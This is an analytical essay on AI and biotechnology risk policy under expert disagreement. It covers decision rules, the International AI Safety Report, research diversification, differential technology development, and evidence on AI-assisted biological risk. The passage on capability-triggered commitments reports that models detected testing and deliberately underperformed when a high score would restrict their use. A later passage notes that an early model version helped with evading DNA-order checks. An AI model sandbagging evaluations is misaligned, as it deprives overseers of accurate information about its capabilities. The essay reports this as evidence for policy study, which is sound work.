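People who cannot agree on how much weight to give each expert can use a rule called minimax regret. They work out how much they would regret each choice if each expert turned out to be right, and pick the choice whose worst regret is smallest. Suppose the precaution costs 15. If the government buys it and the optimist is right, it will have paid 15 to avoid an average loss of 1, a regret of 14. If it doesn't buy and the pessimist is right, it will have accepted an average loss of 20 to save 15, a regret of 5. So it should not buy. At a cost of 8, the regret is 7 for buying and 12 for not buying, so it should buy.

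With two experts, this rule gives the same answer as the arithmetic mean, which is that the government should pay up to 10.5 for precautions. With more experts, it gives the most extreme ones too much influence. If a third expert says 90%, the limit rises to 45.5, even if a hundred others agree with the optimist. Any expert who wants more precautions can therefore raise the limit by exaggerating the risk.

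A commitment triggered by an observed capability can work better, because people who disagree about what will happen may agree about what to do if it does. Suppose the loss can occur only if AI learns to copy itself without human help, and both experts think the loss would then have a 25% chance of occurring. The optimist gives AI a 4% chance of learning this and the pessimist gives it 80%, so their overall estimates of the loss are 1% and 20%. The government could promise to buy the precaution, at a cost of 15, only if AI shows this ability. The table gives the average cost each expert would expect.

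| Policy | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 20 |
| Buy now | 15 | 15 |
| Buy if AI learns to copy itself | 0.6 | 12 |

Both experts prefer the commitment, so the government doesn't have to decide which of them is right. Several AI companies have made commitments of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though the frameworks differ in what triggers action and what the company then does.

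The commitment fails if nobody notices the ability in time. If tests missed it half the time, the pessimist would expect a loss of 16 under the policy and would rather accept a loss of 15 now. The danger is real. Bengio and colleagues describe models that can detect when they are being tested, and experiments in which models scored lower when given information that a high score would restrict their use. People may also disagree about what the trigger means. In Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 project, sceptics and worried experts would have disagreed almost as much after learning the answer to one of their best cruxes.

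The government could instead pay for information before deciding. Suppose it trusts the two experts equally, the precaution costs 15, and a study could reveal which expert is right. Without the study, the government would not buy the precaution, and its expected cost would be 10.5. With the study, it would buy the precaution only if the pessimist was right, so its expected cost would be (1 + 15)/2 = 8. The study is therefore worth up to 2.5. If the precaution cost only 0.5, the study would be worth nothing, because the government would buy the precaution no matter which expert was right.

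A study takes time, however, and the loss may come before it ends. If a fifth of the danger falls before then, the study is worth only about 0.8. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. There may also be no study that could settle the question.

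### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit in 2023, so that they could work from a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts, some of whom disagree sharply with each other, contributed to the 2026 edition. Kapoor was one of its writers, and Narayanan and Hinton were among its senior advisers.

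The contributors didn't have to agree on everything. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a full version. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government, so Narayanan's name on it isn't evidence that he now shares Bengio's view of the danger.

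Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors disagree about how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They report much more agreement on the state of the evidence. For example, contributors largely agreed that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, and that ways of managing its risks were getting better but still insufficient.

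They give no combined probability that people will lose control of AI. They write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. They then divide the question into three parts: whether AI will be able to undermine human control, whether it will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy it where it has the opportunity. This helps readers see what the experts disagree about. But "some" and "others" could describe an even split or one dissenter among a hundred, so readers can't tell how much weight to give each side.

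When they do quote probabilities, they report each group's separately. One question was whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, and the report gives both figures without averaging them.

Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios for what AI could do in 2030. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. It could slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did, or continue steadily, as computer chips did for decades. Or it could accelerate, as DNA sequencing did after 2000, and AI could match or surpass people at most or all mental work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and don't rank them. They advise planning for several, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. But a government with a limited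 budget still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

They also make no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for people with such different views to work together. The advisers in Lackey's account of expertise likewise supply evidence and leave the decision to others.

An agreed text can go out of date quickly, though. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025. It estimated that, if the trend continued, AI would be able to complete hours-long software projects with an 80% success rate by 2027 or 2028. By METR's measure, Mythos Preview could already do so in May 2026, three months after the report came out.

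## Does spreading research across several technologies lower the overall risk?

An investor who can't tell which companies will do well can buy shares in many of them. Similarly, a government that can't tell whose forecast of AI to trust could divide its research money among AI, biotechnology and other fields.

The investor gains because good and bad results partly cancel out. Suppose each share returns 5% a year on average, and its return typically varies by 20 percentage points either way. If the shares rise and fall independently, a portfolio split evenly among n of them still returns 5% on average, but the typical variation shrinks to 20/√n points, or 4 points with 25 shares. If the shares always moved together, splitting the money among them would not reduce the variation. That is why finance theory relies on covariance, which measures how closely share prices have moved together in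 the past, as Stirling (2007) notes in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*.

Diversification limits the loss from each failure, but it doesn't make failures rarer. If each company has an independent 2% chance of going bankrupt in a year, someone who splits her money equally among 25 of them has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one fail. She can live with that because each bankruptcy costs her only 4% of her money. But a successful AI programme would not make up for a global catastrophe, such as an engineered virus that killed most of humanity.

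### When dividing the effort helps

If one failure is enough to ruin everything, a government should care about the chance that at least one field fails. Let pᵢ be the probability that field i causes a catastrophe. If the fields are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ means "multiply together". Each 1 − pᵢ is the chance that a field causes no catastrophe, so their product is the chance that none of them does.

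Dividing a fixed amount of effort may raise or lower this figure, depending on how quickly the risk in each field grows with the effort. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a field that receives a share x of the effort has a probability of catastrophe of

0.10 × x^k.

Putting all the effort into one field gives a 10% risk whatever k is. The table shows the risk when a government splits the effort evenly between two such fields.

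| k | Risk in each field | Risk of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 13.6% |

When k is 2, halving the effort cuts a field's risk to a quarter, so two half-sized programmes together carry about half the risk of one full-sized programme. A k of 2 could describe a technology that becomes dangerous only after an enormous programme.

When k is 1, halving the effort in a field halves its risk, so splitting the effort between two fields gives each a 5% risk. The chance that at least one fails is 9.75%, barely below the original 10%. The small difference arises because adding the two risks counts the chance that both fields fail (0.05 × 0.05) twice.

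When k is 0.5, a field with half the effort still carries 71% of the risk it would carry with the full effort. Most of the danger comes from the early discoveries, so a government that opens a second field faces that danger twice. The value of k makes more difference as the number of fields grows. Spreading the same effort over ten fields gives a risk of about 1% if k is 2, 9.6% if k is 1, and 27% if k is 0.5.

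Nobody has measured k for any real field, and there are reasons to expect it to vary. In *Differential Technology Development*, Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg writes that some technologies need heavy investment before they take off, while research in a new area often yields a lot of knowledge at first and less later. If danger grows with what people can do, k would be above 1 in the early years of the first kind of technology and below 1 in the second kind of field.

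The calculation also assumes that the fields are independent. Suppose both would cause a catastrophe only in the same circumstances, such as a war between great powers. With k at 1, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then 5%, about half the figure for independent fields. Correlation makes diversification less useful to an investor, but here it lowers the chance of any catastrophe because the bad outcomes overlap. Correlation would be harmful if people could survive one catastrophe but not two, because the chance of both is 5% when the fields are perfectly correlated and only 0.25% when they are independent.

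A more serious problem is that the total research effort may not be fixed. AI companies wouldn't spend less because a government had started a biotechnology programme. If a second field receives full effort and the first isn't cut back, each carries a 10% risk. Diversifying in this way raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 10% to 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

### Diversity as a hedge against ignorance

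Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, lists many reasons for supporting a mix of technologies, including that it leaves people better able to cope with ignorance and surprise. People who don't know which field is dangerous can spread their research across several and avoid committing all of it to the wrong one.

This argument is weaker for catastrophes than it sounds. Suppose one field carries a 10% risk at full effort and another only 2%, and nobody knows which is which. A government that picks one at random faces an average risk of 6%. If it splits the effort evenly and k is 1, the risk is 5.95%, because the split rules out both the worst choice and the best one. A cautious investor would accept a lower average return to avoid a large loss, but splitting research has no equivalent benefit, because a coin toss between risks of 2% and 10% produces a catastrophe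 as often as a certain risk of 6%. k also matters just as much when nobody knows which field is riskier. The split carries a risk of 3% if k is 2 and 8.4% if k is 0.5.

Diversification becomes much more useful if people can learn from it. Suppose k is still 1, and the government splits its effort for the first quarter of a programme, discovers which field is more dangerous, and moves everything to the safer one. If the risk builds up evenly over time, the total is about 3%, half the risk of choosing at random or keeping the split to the end.

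The government has to learn about the danger early enough to prevent the catastrophe. The historian David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's development, when control would be easiest, people know too little about its harms to regulate it well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls his argument the best-known statement of a basic tension between knowing enough to control a technology and having the power to do so.

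When a variety of people study a technology's risks, they can discover them sooner. Rathenau Instituut's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* gives the example of neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. Three of them were banned only after scientists and campaign groups had exposed flaws in the earlier risk assessments. The institute also suggests that funders make research programmes pay for their own critics, as a Dutch nanotechnology programme did. This kind of diversity doesn't require opening a new field, so it avoids most of the extra risk in the calculations above.

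Learning that a technology is dangerous helps only if people can still switch to another. A technology that arrives early can set standards, attract most of the investment and influence the rules, which makes it hard for alternatives to catch up. The history website Technology's Stories mentions civil nuclear power, whose designs still reflect the military priorities behind early reactors. Keeping several technologies in development is one way to avoid this lock-in.

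Companies may not spread their research widely enough on their own. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2011) modelled how researchers choose between improving a current technology and working on an alternative that people will want later. He found that they can neglect the alternative even when society would benefit from it. The version he published in 2012 opens with the example of the transport industry, where nearly all research went into petrol vehicles for decades, although it was widely known that alternatives would have a large market one day.

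The economist Samuel Kortum explains the reason in his 2012 comment on Acemoglu's chapter. Electric cars have no mass market yet, so someone who improves them now won't earn much right away. By the time the market arrives, a newer invention may have replaced hers. If the chance of being replaced is 10% each year and the market is ten years away, she has only a 35% chance of still having something to sell, even if later inventors learned a great deal from her work.

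Acemoglu's argument is about lost benefits, though, and a subsidy that rescues a neglected field could just as easily speed up a dangerous one.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger and colleagues, examined whether AI research has become less diverse, using three measures of the topics AI papers cover. One measures balance, or how evenly papers are spread over topics. Another, the Weitzman measure, adds up how different the topics are from each other and ignores how many papers each has. The third, Rao-Stirling, takes each pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, and adds up the results. On this measure, two topics a distance of 1 apart score 0.25 if each has half the papers, but 0.09 if one has 90%.

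On the Weitzman measure, diversity grew early and then stagnated. With a different distance calculation, it rose again in later years before dropping in 2020. The Weitzman measure also differed from the other measures in timing, so the answer depends partly on what people mean by diversity. The data end in 2020, more than two years before GPT-4, so they don't show how narrow the field is now.

Stirling's definition of diversity combines the number of types, how evenly they are represented, and how different they are from one another. In his view, an electricity system that draws equally on several fossil fuels is less diverse than one that draws equally on coal, nuclear power and renewables. The same test is useful for a research programme. If ten laboratories all train similar AI models and one discovers a fundamental danger in its approach, the other nine offer no safer alternative.

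Stirling also acknowledges that diversity is rarely a "free lunch", because diversifying on purpose means supporting options that people would otherwise rank lower, and it sacrifices economies of scale. He warns that advocates sometimes praise diversity because they want money for one particular option. A biotechnology company that asks for part of the AI budget in the name of diversification would benefit financially from getting it.

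My invented numbers leave out benefits, which any real decision would have to include. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) modelled two research paths with uncertain harms. He found that the best policy depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefits, and that there can be a reason to put more resources into a harmful technology instead of spreading them. He presents this as a challenge to common intuitions about diversification.

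### Bostrom's urn

Spreading research across several technologies does little to reduce the risk that worries the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either always or unless people take extraordinary measures. He thinks luck explains why nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and a ball can't be put back once it is drawn.

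Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to make that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would have been thousands of such people.

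The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals from causing harm and at cooperating with each other. Devastation includes outcomes less severe than extinction, since Bostrom defines it as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

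A black ball could be a weapon that anyone can make, but it could also be one that rewards whichever country strikes first, or a profitable activity whose small harms add up to a disaster when billions of people take part. It could also be an experiment that goes wrong. Before the first atomic test, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 another team predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one type of lithium. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation.

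It is tempting to reply that people have made thousands of inventions and survived them all. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how reassuring that should be. After 1,000 safe draws, the rule puts the chance of a black ball on the next draw at 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. But the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 draws is

1 − 1,001/2,001,

or about 50%. A clean record is weaker evidence than usual here, too, since nobody would be around to study any other kind. On the other hand, the rule treats all inventions as alike, and most of them, such as a better zip, could never threaten anyone.

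Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, adding a field at full effort means more draws and more danger. Spreading the same effort across more fields doesn't obviously change the number of draws. It raises the risk if black balls tend to be among a field's early discoveries, which take little effort, as when k is 0.5. It lowers the risk if they tend to come at the end of long and expensive programmes.

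The urn also doesn't give people a reason to stop all research. Bostrom thinks stopping would be unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He would rather steer research away from particular dangers. For example, laser separation of uranium would make bomb material easier to produce, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy could make up for that.

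### Changing the order of inventions

Research in another field can lower the overall risk if it protects people from the dangers of other technologies. A new vaccine programme adds some danger of its own but may remove a greater danger from engineered diseases. AI and biotechnology can each raise or lower the other's risks. The formula for the probability of at least one catastrophe leaves out these effects, which is why adding a field can only increase the risk in that formula.

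Bostrom has argued since 2002 for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other hazards. He calls this differential technological development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for governments, research funders and companies. They think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the number of fields. They later renamed the idea in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

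Timing can matter even if people eventually invent everything they can. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until a defence against it exists, and none afterwards. The total risk is 9.6% if the defence comes ten years after the technology, 2% if it comes two years after, and zero if it comes first. Sandberg, who worked with Sandbrink on the proposal, gives the example of vaccines and long sea voyages. There was no strong reason why vaccines had to come second, and he thinks the opposite order would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

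Three kinds of technology can reduce the risk from another:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, for example, electronic locks made it harder to misuse nuclear weapons.
- Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but limit the damage, as disease surveillance does for engineered viruses.
- Substitutes do the same job with less danger, as solar power does for coal.

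Sandbrink and colleagues cite clean energy as evidence that people can deliberately change the order in which technologies develop. Governments and companies supported solar power for decades while it was too expensive to compete, and its price fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total sold. According to the first version of their paper, the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, so it doesn't always depend on spotting the danger at the start.

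Speeding up a protective technology also has a practical advantage over banning a dangerous one, because a ban fails if any one group ignores it. Suppose 20 funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse, and the formula is the same as the one for independent fields. If each funder instead has a 20% chance of recognising the value of a protective project, there is a 99% chance that at least one will support it. Diversity among funders therefore helps protective projects get support, but it also raises the risk that someone will fund a dangerous one.

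### Who can tell which technologies are protective?

Developing technologies in a safer order was supposed to help when forecasters disagree, but it also depends on forecasts, because somebody has to know which technologies are dangerous and which protect. Bostrom concedes this, and suggests imagining that the balls in his urn of inventions have textures that give some clue to their colour. Sandbrink and colleagues likewise say that their approach requires people to anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing, and conclude that both are "sometimes viable". *How DARPA can anticipate downside risk*, from the Institute for Progress, recommends that the American defence research agency order its programmes in this way, and relies on better forecasting to identify which technologies favour attackers.

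People have been wrong about how new technologies would affect war. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet censors let him publish his work because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then translated it and used it to develop stealth bombers.

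The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks the problem is more fundamental than a few mistakes. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he reports that thoughtful, well-informed people often tell him that a technology is obviously defensive or obviously offensive, but contradict each other. A shield against nuclear missiles can protect a country, but may also make it more willing to attack, since it has less to fear from retaliation. Brain implants might help people keep up with advanced AI, or help a government control people. Bostrom lists some forms of geoengineering among the technologies not to develop, while others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change.

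Judgments about which technologies are protective can change. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting, because it could help people defend themselves against self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether the classification just follows what people fear most at the time. But Sandberg notes that some people still argue for reaching safe superintelligence fairly quickly, because the world remains exposed to other dangers until then. Whether AI research counts as a danger or a defence depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI, a question Hinton and LeCun cannot settle.

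This objection is strongest for distant and general-purpose technologies. Nielsen agrees that we can often tell whether a current technology makes people safer, as with fire-resistant building materials. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. These judgments don't require predicting when something will happen, which is what long-range forecasters have been worst at.

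A funder needs to be more confident in a technology when being wrong about it would do more harm. Suppose a technology would lower the overall risk by 2 percentage points if it mainly helps defenders and raise it by 6 if it mainly helps attackers. She should support it only if she is more than 75% sure that it mainly helps defenders. Missile shields might be a case like this, and experts disagree about them so much that few people could be that confident.

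If the technology could raise the risk by only 0.1 points, being 5% sure would be enough. Sandberg's clearest example, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, is of this kind. Researchers are developing it because large quantum computers could break nearly all of today's encryption. It is hard to see how this new encryption could cause a catastrophe, and people who disagree about when quantum computers will arrive can still agree to fund it now.

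## Do AI and biotechnology carry separate risks, or does each change the other?

The simplest formula for the risk from several technologies does not suit AI and biotechnology well, because it assumes that they are independent, meaning that news about one gives no reason to change an estimate for the other. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main general model, and that OpenAI gave it no extra training. The company changed only which questions it answers and who may use it. If a government split its budget between AI and biotechnology, some of the AI money would therefore also pay for biology.

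### What biosecurity experts expected

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (the prevention of dangerous outbreaks) and 22 of the best general forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The 2022 tournament used a much higher threshold, the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

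The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The experts' two figures would have been the same if they had thought AI had no effect on the risk. The general forecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% amounts to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

The two figures also suggest how unlikely the experts thought it was that AI would do so well. Let q be the probability that it would, and r the risk of an epidemic if it did not. For a single consistent forecaster,

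0.3 = 1.5q + r(1 − q).

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Medians from a group don't have to obey this rule exactly, but the result fits the participants' forecasts, since most of them did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen from their own specialities, even with internet access.

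Someone who took the conditional forecast literally would have multiplied the risk by five. But when the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters later in 2025, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But a high score on the virology test may have alarmed people more when they imagined it than after it happened. Policymakers should therefore be wary of relying on conditional forecasts to decide what to do if AI reaches a given level.

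The institute also asked how much safeguards could reduce the risk. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With two kinds of safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and stop users from tricking those models into giving forbidden answers, and major economies would have to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The second safeguard applies to biotechnology companies, but part of its value comes from limiting a danger that AI creates. The United States has since introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

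### What novices did in a laboratory

A few months before o3's result, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological risk. A test score doesn't refute that conclusion, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know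 which group anyone was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is consistent with anything from AI slightly hindering people to helping them substantially.

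The study also tested only part of the problem, because participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. Having to do those things would have made success harder. On the other hand, participants had just four hours of training in using AI, and two-fifths of those with AI never gave it a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

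A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and practising, which a chatbot can't easily teach. RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. These explanations affect how long the result will stay relevant, because manual skill may remain a barrier for some time, while newer models could give better advice within months.

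Novices already do much better with AI when the work takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, found that AI could bring people with little biology training to expert level or beyond.

### Virologists misjudged the novices

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the wet lab results before they came out.

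| Median forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts. They seem to have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by a third, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists may therefore have judged AI's contribution fairly well but overestimated the novices. We can't be sure, because there were only 17 virologists and the pooled estimate is uncertain.

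Superforecasters predicted this trial more accurately than experts did, but experts were more accurate on AI benchmarks. A forecaster who habitually expects little change would score well on this trial and badly on those benchmarks, so neither result shows which group understands how AI will affect biology.

Most forecasters changed their estimates little after learning the result. Among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That raised the median estimate to 0.7%, so the forecasters think laboratory results matter. But they didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate in a 2030 repeat of the trial was 11%.

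### What AI companies say about their own models

AI companies decide for themselves whether a model has become biologically dangerous. They publish their conclusion in a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. The table gives the thresholds used for two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026.

| Company and threshold | What the model could do | Company's own verdict |
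|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Treated as reached |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without people | Not reached |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help someone with basic technical training make known weapons | Treated as reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons | Not reached |

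The companies present the lower verdicts, which look inconsistent with the novice trial, as precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's marker for High on three of four tests, and that further laboratory studies may change the company's conclusion. Two of those tests may now be too easy to be informative. The models are also more than a year newer than most of those in the trial.

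The higher verdicts depend more on judgment. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented published research, and made errors that a user without the right background missed (Anthropic, 2026). In June the company had been less confident about an earlier model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* called the verdict on new weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

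Outsiders have checked some of this. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, from the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts and had disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability and no sudden jump. It also reports that one early version, tested with some protections switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading checks on DNA orders. In response, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full protections had always refused.

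There is much weaker evidence about real misuse. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended or whether AI gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

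### Could AI make people safer from disease?

AI could also lower biological risk by helping researchers detect outbreaks, design vaccines and find treatments. If AI raised the annual risk of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, better defences would have to prevent four out of five such epidemics to return the risk to 0.3%.

The same advance can often help both attackers and defenders. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked and killed *E. coli*. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the interviewer presents the creation of new bacterial viruses as a warning, while her guest, the biologist Steph Guerra, hopes AI will bring faster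 cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also helped fund the novice trial, makes a similar point about AI agents that can run several specialised biology programs through a whole project.

The evidence of benefits so far comes mostly from computer-based tests and early trials. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% on a medicinal chemistry test, up from 28.9% for the previous version, but test scores were a poor guide to novices' success in the laboratory and are no better a guide to new medicines. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported a trial in patients of a lung drug it had discovered with AI. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients, too few to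 establish that the drug works, and a lung drug of this kind would not help stop an epidemic.

Faster design may not speed up vaccines much either. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. To make a large difference, AI would have to shorten those stages or help people prepare vaccines before an outbreak. AI may help more with detection. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection.

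Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant both to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### Biotechnology instead of AI

Some people who fear advanced AI want to use biotechnology to make humans more intelligent. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide halt to developing more powerful AI, and suggested using the time to raise human intelligence so that more capable people could work out how to build AI safely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, compared possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He favours choosing or changing genes before birth.

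Embryo selection is the method closest to current practice. A couple having fertility treatment would choose among several embryos by using their genes to predict a trait. The expected gain is

σ × E(n),

where σ is how much the predictions typically vary among one couple's embryos and E(n) is how far the best of n embryos usually stands above the average. For ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assumed that researchers would eventually be able to read the relevant genes well enough for σ to reach 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of about 11.5. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used the predictions available at the time and estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points, with a wide range of possible results for any one child.

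Even if the larger figure proved right, the timescale would be a problem. A child born in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053, three years after the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI and decades after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher. Editing the genes of adults would be faster, but nobody has shown that it can raise intelligence, and it would require safely changing many genes in many brain cells. The plan therefore relies on a long halt to AI development. Without one, it would add another programme without reducing the danger from AI.

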